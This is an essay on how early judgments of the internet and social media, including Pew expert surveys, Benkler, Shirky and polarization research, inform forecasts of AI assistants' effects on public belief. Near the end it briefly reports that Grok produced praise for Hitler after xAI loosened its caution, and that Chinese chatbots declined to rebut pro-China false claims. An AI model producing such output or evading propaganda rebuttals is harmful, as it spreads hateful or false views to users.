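# What early judgments of social media teach about forecasting the effects of AI assistants on belief

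## Judging a new medium from its first users

The first evidence about how a new medium affects people's beliefs comes from its first users. Forecasts about the internet and social media relied largely on this kind of evidence, as did experts' answers to a 2004 survey about public debate online. Many current forecasts about AI assistants also rely largely on it. These assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, are conversational programs built on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. What can a few years of use by some people reveal about a medium's later effect on everyone's beliefs?

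Here, an early adopter is someone who takes up a technology while only a small minority uses it. Wilkinson and Thelwall's *Social network site changes over time* summarises Everett Rogers's 1962 theory of how innovations spread, which divides people more finely, into five groups. Innovators try a technology first, and early adopters follow quickly. The early majority waits until enough other people have joined, the late majority joins later, and the laggards may never join. If those groups differ in ways that matter for belief, the typical user of a medium changes as it spreads.

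Early evidence also circulates for a long time. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) describes people who regularly used one major chatbot between April and September 2024. The sample left out the large fraction of people who tried the chatbot only a few times, and the models had improved by the time the study appeared.

### What counts as an effect on belief

An epistemic effect is a change in how accurate people's beliefs are, how they reason, or how much they agree about the facts. These don't always change together. Someone who asks an assistant about a vaccine may come away with a more accurate belief but less practice at weighing evidence, and a whole country can agree on something false.

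Researchers often report such effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit that compares a change with how much scores usually vary between people. If scores on a knowledge test follow a bell curve, a small gain of 0.1 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and a large gain of 0.8 SD moves them to about the 79th.

Most studies measure people one at a time, before and after they use something. Public debate is harder to measure because it depends on who hears whom, which errors get corrected and whether opponents start from the same facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* draws a similar distinction when it introduces its subject by contrasting it with "individual" epistemology.

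We cannot assume that better individual reasoners will make for a better-informed public. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks explain why in *The Independence Thesis*. In their model, a network of scientists chooses repeatedly between lines of research whose results depend partly on luck. Each scientist sees the results of their own and their neighbours' attempts, then chooses again. A scientist who clung to one theory whatever the evidence would do badly alone. Earlier work that they cite suggests that such stubbornness can help a community, because somebody keeps testing a good theory after a run of bad luck has led others to abandon it. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues proved some versions of the claim that individual and group rationality diverge, and showed that other versions are false. The two do not always diverge, but anyone who infers an effect on public debate from an effect on individuals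 needs to justify that step.

### A ranked list and a composed answer

A social media feed is a list of posts by many authors, ordered by software. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes how platforms build a feed in stages. The platform first selects candidate posts from everything it hosts. It then scores each one, partly by predicting whether a particular user will like it, comment on it or keep watching. Finally, it arranges the posts mostly by score, adds advertisements, and makes adjustments so that one author does not fill the screen.

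Many of those posts come from strangers. Only half the candidate posts for X's main feed come from sources the user opted in to see. The code that X released in January 2026 likewise combines posts from followed accounts with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Early feeds were often chronological, showing posts from followed accounts, newest first. The large platforms later moved to engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to react to them.

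An AI assistant takes a question in ordinary language and composes one answer. The model draws on what it learned in training and, in many products, on web pages it has just retrieved, and it presents all of this material in the same voice.

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this contrast with 11,000 real search queries. Ordinary Google search returned nine or ten links for each query. A GPT model with web search cited a median of three sources and wrote the answer itself. It also used 40% fewer tentative words ("maybe", "perhaps") than the same model without search, so the amount of doubt a reader sees depends on the system's prose as well as on the evidence. The model was GPT-4o-mini, and much stronger models now exist, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The difference in form remains, because a reader with a list of links can compare the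 sources, while a system that composes an answer has already done most of the comparing where the reader can't see it.

A ranked feed is designed to be different for every user, whereas an assistant, as the journalist Dylan Matthews points out in *Pro-social media*, behaves in roughly the same way for everyone until the user supplies some context. This is clearer within one product than across products. Huang and colleagues compared the 100 websites that each system cited most, and the GPT model's list shared only about a quarter of its entries with Google's. But assistants that cite different sources may still give similar answers. Matthews found that rival assistants gave similar accounts of the same disputed video.

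The two forms can also mix. When people on X ask Grok in the replies to settle an argument, its composed answer appears in a ranked list.

### The forecast as a formula

Suppose someone wants to know the average epistemic effect of a medium on its users at time $t$. Divide the users into groups that respond differently. The average is then

$$E(t)=\sum_g s_g(t)\,e_g(v_t,a_t)$$

where $s_g(t)$ is group $g$'s share of all users at that time and $e_g$ is the average effect on a member of the group. The effect depends on $v_t$, the version of the product, and on $a_t$, the level of adoption, meaning the proportion of the population that uses the medium.

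An early study estimates $E(0)$. Anyone who offers that number as a forecast has fixed the shares, the version and the level of adoption at their starting values. The gap between the later truth and the early estimate splits exactly into one piece for each:

$$E(t)-E(0)=\sum_g\big[s_g(t)-s_g(0)\big]\,e_g(v_0,a_0)$$
$$\qquad+\sum_g s_g(t)\big[e_g(v_t,a_0)-e_g(v_0,a_0)\big]$$
$$\qquad+\sum_g s_g(t)\big[e_g(v_t,a_t)-e_g(v_t,a_0)\big]$$

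The top line, change of users, is the error of assuming that later users will respond as the first users did. The middle line, change of product, is the error of assuming that the product will keep its early design and aims. The bottom line, change of scale, is the error of assuming that effects seen among few users will hold when most people use the medium.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the factors in the top two lines can matter. Curious users, who check what they read and ask follow-up questions, gain 0.2 SD in accuracy from an assistant. Everyone else loses 0.1 SD. Curious people make up 80% of early users but only 25% of the population, all of whom eventually use the assistant. Later, the company makes a product change that lowers every user's accuracy by 0.05 SD.

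| Situation (invented numbers) | Share of curious users | Effect on curious users | Effect on others | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early users, early product | 80% | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| Whole population, early product | 25% | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.025 |
| Whole population, later product | 25% | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.075 |

The assistant is the same in the top and middle rows, and each curious user still gains what the early study found. The average changes sign because curious users have fallen below a third of all users, which is the break-even share for these numbers. The product change raises the break-even share to a half. A bigger early study would not have helped, since it would only have measured the +0.14 more precisely.

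The table has no row for change of scale. Early data supply no number to put in it.

### Where the errors have turned up

In *What Can We Learn From Experiments?*, Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind ask whether a researcher who finds an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in an experiment should expect the same effect across a city or country. Often the researcher should not, because the people who stand to gain most have the strongest reason to take part.

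Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured the problem on an unusually large scale. The company Opower mailed households reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013 it had run 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used the first ten trials, which covered 508,000 households, to predict the average effect in the next 101, adjusting for known differences between households. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. For comparison, press reports put the typical saving at around 2 percent. Utilities in environmentalist areas had signed up first, and their customers responded more. Utilities had also started with heavy energy users, who had more to cut.

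The early evidence was misleading even though it was good, with ten replications and half a million households, because researchers can adjust only for characteristics that somebody recorded. A study of AI assistants can adjust for age and education fairly easily, but its data are much less likely to include users' curiosity or their habit of checking claims.

Users do not always change as much as theory predicts, however. Wilkinson and Thelwall expected the membership of MySpace, once the most popular social network, to shift between 2007 and 2010. The most common age of its active US members rose only from 15 to 17, and the female majority and the share of private profiles stayed about the same. Over roughly the same period, the median number of friends for new US members rose from 12 to 96, probably because the site had added an automated friend finder. A forecaster who considered only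 who would join would have missed this larger change in the product.

Products can change faster than researchers publish. In 2020 Meta and a team of outside academics ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that gave some users a chronological feed. The political scientist Kevin Munger observes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that by the time the results appeared in 2023, Instagram had moved to a far more algorithmic feed under pressure from TikTok, and nobody could repeat the experiment on the earlier product. Munger has argued more generally that knowledge about online behaviour goes out of date too quickly to accumulate in the usual way. A reply, *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, calls that view too pessimistic about what researchers can do in practice. Both positions allow for some findings to last longer than others. A finding about how people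 read lists may hold for years, even if a finding about one ranking formula applies only until the formula changes.

Assistants probably make the difficulty worse, because a company can replace the model overnight and keep the same name. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model updates during a study as one of the threats to a sound result, and advises researchers to treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration rather than about AI in general.

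*Will It Scale* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2024) gives a simple example from Seattle of how results can change with scale. In a small experiment, Uber riders who received a $5 coupon took more rides, and the extra earnings covered the discount. When Uber extended the offer to a larger group, there were too few drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and overall demand fell. The small trial could not have revealed this, because a few extra riders do not cause a shortage.

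Something similar can happen with beliefs. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of one another. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes mostly cancel out. If all 101 instead adopt the answer of an assistant that is right 70% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 70% of the time, because they all make the same mistakes. Someone who never uses an assistant but adopts the majority's answer also drops from 98% to 70% accuracy. If only two or three of the 101 had used the assistant, the majority's accuracy would barely have changed.

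These numbers are also invented, and the case is extreme, since real people do not all defer completely to one source. But parts of it are realistic. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI help with forecasting as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult the same authoritative source. Earlier research on crowds found that correlated errors make group estimates worse.

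### Why early data are silent about scale

Researchers can reduce the other two errors. They can guard against change of users by recruiting people who would otherwise not have signed up for years, and against change of product by testing several versions. They can't easily vary the level of adoption, because a society has only one at a time. In an early trial, both the people with the assistant and the comparison group live among neighbours, journalists and politicians who mostly do not use it. The trial therefore estimates $e_g$ at $a_0$, and adding participants only makes that estimate more precise. A university where nearly everyone uses an assistant is closer to the later situation, but its members are unusual users and still get much of their news from outside.

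Waiting for wider adoption creates a different problem, because once most people use assistants, the comparison group uses them too. Any effect that reaches everybody, such as a change in what newspapers print, cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. The Meta experiments had the same limit. Munger quotes the researchers as saying that their design "cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", the economists' term for what happens after everyone has adjusted to everyone else. Forecasts of effects at scale therefore have to rely on theory, on comparisons between places that adopted at different speeds, and on older media.

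The early estimate in the worked example was too favourable, but early estimates can also be too unfavourable. If the two effects stay the same but the people who lose 0.1 SD make up 80% of early users and 25% of the population, the average effect is −0.04 SD at first and +0.125 SD later. Allcott makes the same point about trials. Organisations that volunteer to test a new programme may already run several good ones, so the new one may add less there than it would elsewhere. A later version of a product may also be more accurate than the one that alarmed its first critics. Wider use can help as well. One person who brings a correct answer from an assistant to friends who all believe a rumour may persuade nobody, but the rumour might never take hold if each of them had already checked it.

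## What experts predicted about the internet and public debate, and how far they were wrong

In September 2004 the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group in Washington, emailed technology experts and social analysts to ask how the internet would affect society by 2014. Facebook was seven months old and open only to students at certain universities, and Twitter did not exist. The replies show what well-informed people expected of online debate just before social media spread. Pew published them the following January, so nobody could revise them with hindsight.

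*The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports the answers of 1,286 people to a Pew survey. About half had been online before 1993. Roughly a third belonged to academic institutions, and another third worked for companies or consulting firms. Pew encouraged the people it invited to forward the survey to colleagues and friends, so the sample was not random and the percentages describe only those who replied. Respondents could agree with each prediction, disagree with it or "challenge" it, which usually meant objecting to its premise or wording.

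| Prediction for 2014 | Agreed | Disagreed | Challenged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of zealots will solidify and grow | 48% | 22% | 11% | 19% |
| Civic involvement will increase substantially | 42% | 29% | 13% | 17% |
| Larger social networks will raise trust in society | 39% | 20% | 27% | 15% |
| Most people will filter out opposing views, which will polarize debate | 32% | 37% | 13% | 18% |
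| Most Americans will vote securely online, which will raise turnout | 32% | 35% | 15% | 18% |

The row on polarization is weaker evidence that the experts were wrong than it looks. Of the people who simply agreed or disagreed, 46% agreed. The full prediction was also a chain of three steps: most people would screen out views that challenged their own, debate would polarize further as a result, and consensus on public problems would become difficult or impossible. Someone who gave the first step an 80% chance, the second a 70% chance if the first happened, and the third a 60% chance if the first two happened would give the whole chain about a 34% chance. That person should have disagreed with the prediction, despite thinking each step likely once the previous one had happened. One respondent complained that the questions usually ran "first A will happen and that will cause B, which will cause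 C". The survey shows that half of the experts disagreed with or challenged a strong statement that public debate would go badly, not that most of them expected it to go well.

The experts more readily expected trouble at the fringes. B. Keith Fulton, a vice president at Verizon, wrote that "crazy folk will find crazy folk" online, but that most people would go to trusted sites, and so political debate should improve as the internet spread. Respondents challenged the prediction about trust at a higher rate than any other in the survey. Many accepted that people would have larger networks but denied that they would trust one another more. One called the statement "a horrible generalization" that focused on the U.S. technology elite.

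### Arguing from one's own internet

Pew ran the survey with Elon University, whose *The 2004 Survey* includes many of the written explanations. Peter Van Ness expected people to meet more opposing views. He explained, "My personal experience is that people are engaging in constructive, spirited dialogue", and added that they could now check their facts quickly. There is no reason to doubt his account, but people who debated politics online in 2004 had probably gone looking for a debate, so he could not judge from them how other people would behave.

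An anonymous respondent drew the opposite lesson from personal experience. The respondent, a progressive, began reading Instapundit, a blog that favoured the Iraq war, every day and ended up supporting the war. They concluded that the internet lets people believe what they want and find others who agree. The story fits the other side at least as well, because the respondent met opposing arguments online and changed their mind.

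Other respondents had better arguments. Alexandra Samuel, then at Harvard, pointed out that people would also gather online as Red Sox fans or Labrador owners, and that nobody can keep politics out of such groups for long, so partisans would keep running into each other. Several respondents said filtering was nothing new, because readers had always chosen newspapers they agreed with. Fox and colleagues also cite a Pew report from October 2004, which found that internet users were not sealing themselves into echo chambers, where people hear only their own side. That may well have been correct for the users of 2004, who mostly found political material by searching, subscribing or following links.

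Fox and colleagues report that one respondent, Northwestern University researcher Eszter Hargittai, wrote in a comment on file-sharing that research would show "the average user knows less than academics/journalists tend to assume". Few of the published comments on politics raise that possibility.

The answers on extremism in Elon University's *The 2004 Surveys* have held up better. Jenkins, a media scholar at MIT, observed that fringe groups had been underrepresented in broadcast media and were if anything overrepresented online, because they adopted new tools quickly. He thought some of their ideas might enter the mainstream as a result. Others expected the internet's openness to protect people. One argued that extreme groups depend on isolating recruits, which would become harder when information was so easy to reach. The science writer Fred Hapgood, quoted in Pew's report, expected the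 number of zealot groups to grow, but not the number of zealots.

### The later surveys

Pew and Elon repeated the exercise every few years with new questions and partly new respondents. In the third round, from December 2007 to March 2008, they asked whether the internet would make people significantly more tolerant by 2020. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III*, 56% of the 578 experts mostly disagreed and 32% mostly agreed.

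Respondents may have been no more pessimistic in 2008 than in 2004. They were given a gloomy statement in 2004 and a cheerful one in 2008, and someone who thinks that technology rarely changes people much would reject both. Several respondents reasoned this way. In Elon University's *The 2008 Survey*, Charles Kenny, an economist at the World Bank, remarked that people had once expected world peace from the telegraph and from television.

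Individual answers are better evidence of a shift. Susan Crawford, a law professor, wrote in 2004 that people are generally nice to each other and that harmful groups would be no more common online than helpful ones. In 2008 she said that five years earlier she would have expected more tolerance, but she now thought that people needed face-to-face contact and a shared goal. Richard Hall, a professor of information science, still agreed with the prediction "based on my experience with the Internet". Van Ness's answer had the same basis, but Hall added that his own might be partly wishful.

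Respondents were optimistic again in the next round. Anderson and Rainie (2010), in *The Future of the Internet*, asked 895 people to choose between two statements about the writer Nicholas Carr, who had argued in *The Atlantic* that easy searching was weakening his ability to concentrate. One statement was that by 2020 the internet would have enhanced human intelligence, because people with more information "become smarter and make better choices". The other was that it would not have, and might have lowered the IQs of heavy users. Among all respondents, 76% chose the optimistic statement, as did 81% of the 371 experts who had taken part regularly.

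Datamation reported that in the same round, 85% agreed that the internet had mostly been a positive force "on my social world" and would become more so. The question was about respondents' own lives, so the answers are sound evidence of how the internet had affected several hundred technology professionals but a poor guide to how it would affect everyone else.

By February 2020 the tone had changed. Pew Research Center and Elon University (2020) summarized a survey of experts on the future of democracy, and one of the main themes was that technology-borne "reality distortion" was crushing already weak trust in democratic institutions. That December, in *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) revisited eight of the forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 and interviewed some of the people behind them, but did not revisit the 2004 question about polarization.

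Carr said that a decade of research had supported him. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued against Carr in 2009, said that he and most of his colleagues had entirely missed the internet's effect on emotion. They had thought of it as a way to find information, because blogs and news feeds were mostly used for that at the time, and had overlooked how much of online life consists of people reacting to each other. Cascio also remembered a fear that Google would make everybody think alike by organizing the world's information, but in 2020 he saw "alternative facts and conflicting realities".

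Christine Boese, a digital strategist, was a pessimist in 2008. She had studied online arguments in the 1990s and expected polarization to grow, but thought it depended on the social distance of online spaces. She was surprised when the same habits took over cable television and then in-person conversations. She also pointed out that in 2007 and 2008 the algorithmic social feed "did not exist as a powerful social force".

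These interviews are good evidence of what three forecasters think they missed, but they do not measure tolerance, trust or intelligence. Vogels and colleagues also chose people whose earlier views made an interesting comparison.

### Sunstein's fear and Benkler's reply

The respondents were partly reacting to an argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom several of them named. In *Republic.com* (2001), he warned that people would use the internet to hear echoes of their own voices. The fullest reply came from Yochai Benkler, another legal scholar, in the chapter *Political Freedom Part 2* of *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). Benkler's summary of Sunstein's case starts with the "Daily Me", an imagined newspaper that each reader tailors to their own interests. If everyone reads one, Sunstein argued, the public loses its common agenda, because people no longer learn what the issues are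 from the same evening news. People then gather in like-minded groups, and social science experiments suggest that discussion in such groups pushes members towards more extreme views.

Benkler first argued that critics should compare the internet with the mass media of the twentieth century, in which a few owners decided who could speak, and not with an ideal debate. His main example was Sinclair, a broadcaster whose stations reached a quarter of American households. Shortly before the 2004 election, Sinclair planned to replace normal programmes on its 62 stations with a film attacking John Kerry, the Democratic candidate. Bloggers and their readers organized a boycott of its local advertisers, an idea that a reader had emailed to one of the leading blogs.

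He then turned to evidence about links. Web links follow a power law, a distribution in which a few sites collect a huge number of links and most collect hardly any. For incoming links, researchers had estimated that the share of pages with $k$ links was roughly

$$P(k)\propto k^{-2.1}$$

so pages with ten incoming links were about 126 times as rare as pages with one. Some critics concluded that the internet had recreated the mass media. Benkler answered that the pattern softens inside small clusters of sites on one topic, where many sites have a moderate number of links. A good observation on a minor blog could therefore win attention within its cluster, pass to the better-known sites there, and reach the wider public from them. Readers and writers did the filtering together, and the most visible sites gave everybody some common subjects.

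Benkler also thought that bloggers' linking habits worked against polarization. Bloggers who attacked an argument usually linked to it, so that readers could see it for themselves. In a study of American political blogs, Adamic and Glance found that about 10% of a typical blog's links crossed the political divide, and about 15% for the most popular blogs. Benkler took this as a sign of substantial contact between the two sides, with each working out its ideas internally before the other took notice.

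That reading was generous even then. If the two sides were about equal in size and bloggers had ignored politics when they linked, about half the links would have gone to the other side. And links show which sites bloggers refer to, not necessarily what their readers read or believe.

A deeper problem is Benkler's quick inference that, since the evidence showed no fragmentation, "it would be surprising to find higher polarization because of the Internet". Two camps can follow each other closely and still move further apart in their views. An anonymous respondent to the 2004 survey had guessed that exposure to opposing views polarizes people when the media exaggerate those views. Cascio's account of 2020 is closer to that guess than to the Daily Me, since he describes people arguing on Facebook and receiving messages that seem designed to provoke them. Sunstein and Benkler disagreed about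 whether people would separate, but both assumed that separation was the main danger.

Benkler saw that his evidence might become outdated. He called a catalogue of current tools "to some extent, self-defeating", because new tools would replace them, and tried to reason from the underlying relationships instead, but those changed too. The filter he described relied on people to decide what deserved a link. Under engagement ranking, software makes much of that decision and may favour a post because it angers people. In the forecast formula, this was a change of product. He also warned that companies that own the infrastructure could make some sites easier to reach and sell the advantage, though he was thinking mainly of broadband providers.

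### Protest and the Arab uprisings

Clay Shirky, who taught new media at New York University, made a more political case for optimism. *The Political Power of Social Media* (Shirky, 2011) opens with Manila in January 2001. Loyalists of President Joseph Estrada had voted to set aside evidence at his impeachment trial, and within two hours thousands of people were gathering at a major crossroads, many of them alerted by forwarded text messages. People sent nearly seven million texts that week. Over a million protesters came in the next few days, and Estrada was soon out of office.

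Shirky also listed Belarus in 2006, Iran in 2009 and Thailand in 2010, where well-connected protesters lost, and complained that the debate was often no more than "dueling anecdotes". He based his own argument instead on a study of the 1948 American election, in which Katz and Lazarsfeld found that mass media alone do not change minds. People first hear an opinion in the media, then form their views by talking it over with friends and family. Shirky reasoned that social media would matter most at this second stage.

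Shirky also predicted that social media would create what soldiers call shared awareness, where each person knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Before the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, corruption in the Chinese building industry was an open secret. After badly built schools collapsed on their children, parents documented the damage and their protests online, and the corruption became public knowledge. The government first allowed reporting on the protests, then began arresting people. Shirky expected such gains to build up over years and decades, and most slowly in the most authoritarian countries.

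The journalist Malcolm Gladwell doubted that online activism could achieve much. In their dispute, Shirky conceded that barely committed people cannot improve the world just by clicking, but he maintained that committed people can use online tools well (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011).

In *The Net Delusion* (2011), Evgeny Morozov argued that Western governments were too hopeful about technology, and that dictators could use the same networks to watch their opponents, spread propaganda and keep everyone else entertained. He suggested that a citizen with plenty of films to download might care less about politics than one with a single dull state channel.

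Protests that began in Tunisia in December 2010 brought down the country's president within a month, and Egypt's president fell in February 2011. Protesters in both countries had used Facebook and Twitter, and many commentators credited the platforms. The political scientist Marc Lynch was more careful, arguing in *After Egypt* that new media had strengthened some abilities of authoritarian states while weakening others, and that the slow growth of a new public sphere might matter more than who won that year.

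Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who studied these movements and often joined them, later explained why the early victories had been hard to keep. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) she compares them with the American civil rights movement, which needed years of dull organizing before it could draw large crowds. That work also taught its members to make decisions together, negotiate and change tactics. A movement that gathers a crowd through social media can skip this work, but then lacks those skills when the government waits or retaliates. A large crowd had therefore become a weaker sign of a movement's strength. Tufekci also described how governments learned to distract people from awkward facts and cast doubt on them, which often served them better than blocking websites.

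Some of the 2004 respondents had predicted something close to this. Mark Rovner, who raised funds online for political causes, expected people to come together around an issue and then disperse. Another predicted that online communities would exercise "episodic political power ... like a swarm of angry bees".

The uprisings are weak evidence about public debate in general. Egypt's army took power in 2013, and Tunisia's president suspended its elected parliament in 2021, but armies, economies and foreign governments all contributed to what happened. These outcomes do count against the hope that connected citizens would soon produce stable democracies. They count much less against Shirky's forecast, which allowed for decades and is therefore hard to refute. His 2008 answer to Pew also shows why it is a mistake to classify forecasters as optimists or pessimists. Asked about tolerance, he predicted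 that the internet would strengthen people's sense of belonging to their own group and break up large, multi-ethnic countries.

### Scoring the predictions by claim

The broadest evidence on outcomes comes from *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023), which covers 496 articles. Digital media use was linked to greater political participation and information consumption, often in autocracies and young democracies. It was also linked to lower political trust, more populism and more polarization, more strongly in established democracies. Most of the articles report correlations, and only a small share used methods that can separate cause from effect.

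| Claim | What respondents expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | It would make people smarter (76%, in 2010) | Access grew greatly; better judgement is unproven |
| Civic participation | A substantial rise (42%, in 2004) | Partly right, more for participation than for membership |
| Extremism | More zealots in tighter groups (48%, in 2004) | Right about groups, doubtful about numbers |
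| Polarization | Half rejected or disputed the prediction (2004) | Polarization rose in the United States; the predicted cause is doubtful |
| Trust | Larger networks would raise it (39%, in 2004) | Probably wrong; political trust goes down with use |

Some of these verdicts are less firm than others because the research didn't measure quite what the experts were asked about. The prediction about civic life included membership of clubs, churches and "perhaps even bowling leagues", but studies of participation tend to count acts such as voting, protesting and contacting officials. A respondent who expected more protest but lower club membership would have had to disagree with the prediction, and may have been right. Pew also asked about trust in society, while much of the research concerns trust in governments and parliaments.

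On extremism, Vogels and colleagues cite a count of over 1,000 active hate groups in the United States in early 2019. They give no earlier figure, so we can't tell from it whether the number has grown. Hapgood's guess that there would be more groups but no more zealots remains plausible.

The 32% who agreed were right that American politics would become more polarized, but partly wrong about the mechanism. The statement they agreed with assumed that users would do the filtering themselves, as in Sunstein's Daily Me. On the platforms that followed, companies did much of the selecting, and they chose content that drew reactions, whether or not users agreed with it.

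In 2004 Lois Ambash, a consultant who feared that people would use filters of their own choosing to shut out opposing views, proposed that publications pair up with their opponents, so that anyone who subscribed to one columnist would also receive a rival. This is a sensible remedy if people never see the other side, but if they constantly see it in its most infuriating form, more exposure of the same kind could make matters worse.

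A few respondents came close to describing the later mechanism. One anonymous writer in Elon University's collection thought that most people would not understand filtering technology or choose their own filters, and that the filtering would happen in "surreptitious and insidious" ways. Another pointed to Amazon, which already recommended books similar to those a customer had bought. These were good guesses, but they deserve limited credit, because when more than a thousand people offer explanations, some will match whatever happens, and nobody in 2004 could have known which ones to believe.

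The wrong predictions involve all three forecasting errors. Van Ness overlooked a change of users when he assumed that later users would debate as he and his acquaintances did. Ranked feeds later replaced the linking among bloggers that Benkler described, which was a change of product. Boese's surprise comes closest to a change of scale. She had studied polarized groups when they were a small part of public life, and did not expect their style of argument to reach people who spent little time online.

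### Whether social media deserves the blame

Scoring these predictions assumes that the internet affected the outcomes, which researchers still dispute. In *Yes, Social Media Really is Undermining Democracy* (2022), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that it did. He ties Twitter and the office messaging program Slack to the endless internal conflicts of progressive organizations, and Donald Trump's tweets to the mob that attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. These cases show that people used the platforms in harmful conflicts, but they can't show how much conflict there would have been without the platforms.

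In a 2017 paper, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups*, the economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined several measures of polarization from American survey data and compared age groups. Polarization had grown most among the oldest Americans, who were the least likely to use the internet or social media. If time online were the main cause, polarization should have grown most among the young.

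The finding is strong evidence against the idea that people become more extreme through their own time online. It is weaker evidence against the idea that social media affects people indirectly. Older Americans watch a lot of television news, and if producers and politicians take their subjects and tone from social media, viewers can be affected without ever opening an account. Boese, who worked at CNN in the 2000s, described something like this when she told Vogels and colleagues that mass media had carried the habits of online quarrels into people's living rooms. A comparison of heavy and light users would miss this effect because it reaches both groups. Studies of broadband's arrival and of people who leave Facebook can test parts of the question more directly.

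The philosopher Dan Williams, in Public Seminar's *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), thinks most critics have the causation backwards. They say that algorithms spread bad information, which misleads people into bad beliefs and then into voting for populists. Williams argues that large numbers of people already held such beliefs. Editors and broadcasters used to keep them out of public view, often for good reason, and social media removed these gatekeepers. Williams cites research by Joe Uscinski and others suggesting that belief in conspiracy theories is no more common than it used to be, and Laurenz Guenther's finding that European members of parliament are much more liberal than their voters on questions such as immigration and crime. A medium that gives audiences what they want will favour views that are popular with voters and rare among elites.

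Williams accepts that engagement ranking makes popular content worse, but denies that it deserves most of the blame. Tom Streeter of the University of Vermont hinted at the same idea in the 2004 survey, when he wrote that the big television networks had probably given people near the centre of power an illusion of national consensus.

If this is right, the early optimists misjudged the public more than the technology. They expected new voices online to sound roughly like the existing ones. Cascio came to a similar view in 2020, saying that he and others had welcomed the internet's help for marginalized voices but had forgotten that some groups are marginal because they do harm.

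The evidence for Williams is uneven. If social media mainly revealed opinions, we would expect the level of conspiracy belief to be stable, but a stable total can hide changes in which theories people believe, how strongly they hold them and whether they act on them. The gap between voters and politicians explains why populist parties had room to grow, but not why they grew when they did, since Williams gives no reason to think the gap is new.

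Revealing opinions can also change them. Williams argues that audiences and politicians learned from social media that populist ideas were more popular than they had realized, and that this made the ideas respectable. Shirky's concept of shared awareness applies here too. The Sichuan parents learned that everyone else also knew about the corruption, and a person with a prejudice can similarly learn that millions share it. Neither case requires false information, but what people are willing to say, and perhaps what they come to believe, may change a good deal.

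## The case that AI assistants will bring beliefs closer to the evidence

Dan Williams thinks social media gave a public voice to opinions that editors used to keep out, and he expects AI assistants to have the opposite effect. In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay from March 2026, he calls them a "technocratising" force, meaning they return influence to experts. The essay builds on an argument Dylan Matthews made earlier that year. At the end of March, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to support the idea with data.

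Proponents claim both that AI assistants will make different people's beliefs converge on a common picture of the facts and that those beliefs will become more accurate. Evidence of convergence alone does not show that beliefs are becoming more accurate.

### Three networks and a few models

Matthews distinguishes media that pull people's sense of reality apart from media that pull it together. Printing pulled it apart in sixteenth-century Europe, partly because readers could lay texts side by side and see where they disagreed. American network television pulled it together. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts. With only three competitors, no network gained much by being different, and all of them relied heavily on official sources. (These figures describe what Americans watched. How far their beliefs converged as a result is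 harder to establish.)

Matthews's main evidence about assistants is a single incident. In January 2026 an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car, and people on X asked Grok whether the video showed her trying to run the agent over. Although Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company, its answer was no, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 agreed with Grok, and Matthews thinks this is because companies train their models on very similar text. He did not compare the models systematically or measure whether anybody changed their mind.

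The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds some reasons to expect agreement. Only large companies and states can afford to train a leading model, and the researchers who train them move between the same few employers. Newspapers, Wikipedia and academic publishers make up a far larger share of the training text than of the internet, and later training steers the models towards mainstream expert opinion. In 2025 xAI tried to make Grok's answers less cautious about giving offence and more sceptical of the media. Within days Grok was producing praise for Hitler, and the company withdrew many of the changes. The Argument takes this as a sign that models are hard to pull away from the mainstream. That seems right, but the episode also shows how quickly a company can change what its users read.

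The agreement also weakens across borders when the questions are about governments. Kelsey Piper, who writes for The Argument, put 15 questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found broadly liberal values in all of them, whatever the language. But a study in *Nature*, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, tested seven Chinese chatbots on false claims that favoured China. The chatbots failed to rebut 53% of the claims, mostly because they declined to answer, while ten Western chatbots failed on 24%. If assistants do bring people together, they may do it separately within each country or language.

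### Experts without the condescension

Williams's central claim is that assistants "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). His argument concerns how assistants answer as well as what they say. A newspaper prints one article for all its readers, whereas an assistant can respond to one person's particular doubt for as long as that person keeps asking. Williams also thinks that people often resist experts because experts can be condescending, and he writes that assistants "deliver expert opinion without such status threats" (quoted in *Will AI Revive the Centre?*, a hostile 2026 post on the blog From Arse to Elbow). He adds that companies have a commercial reason to make their assistants accurate.

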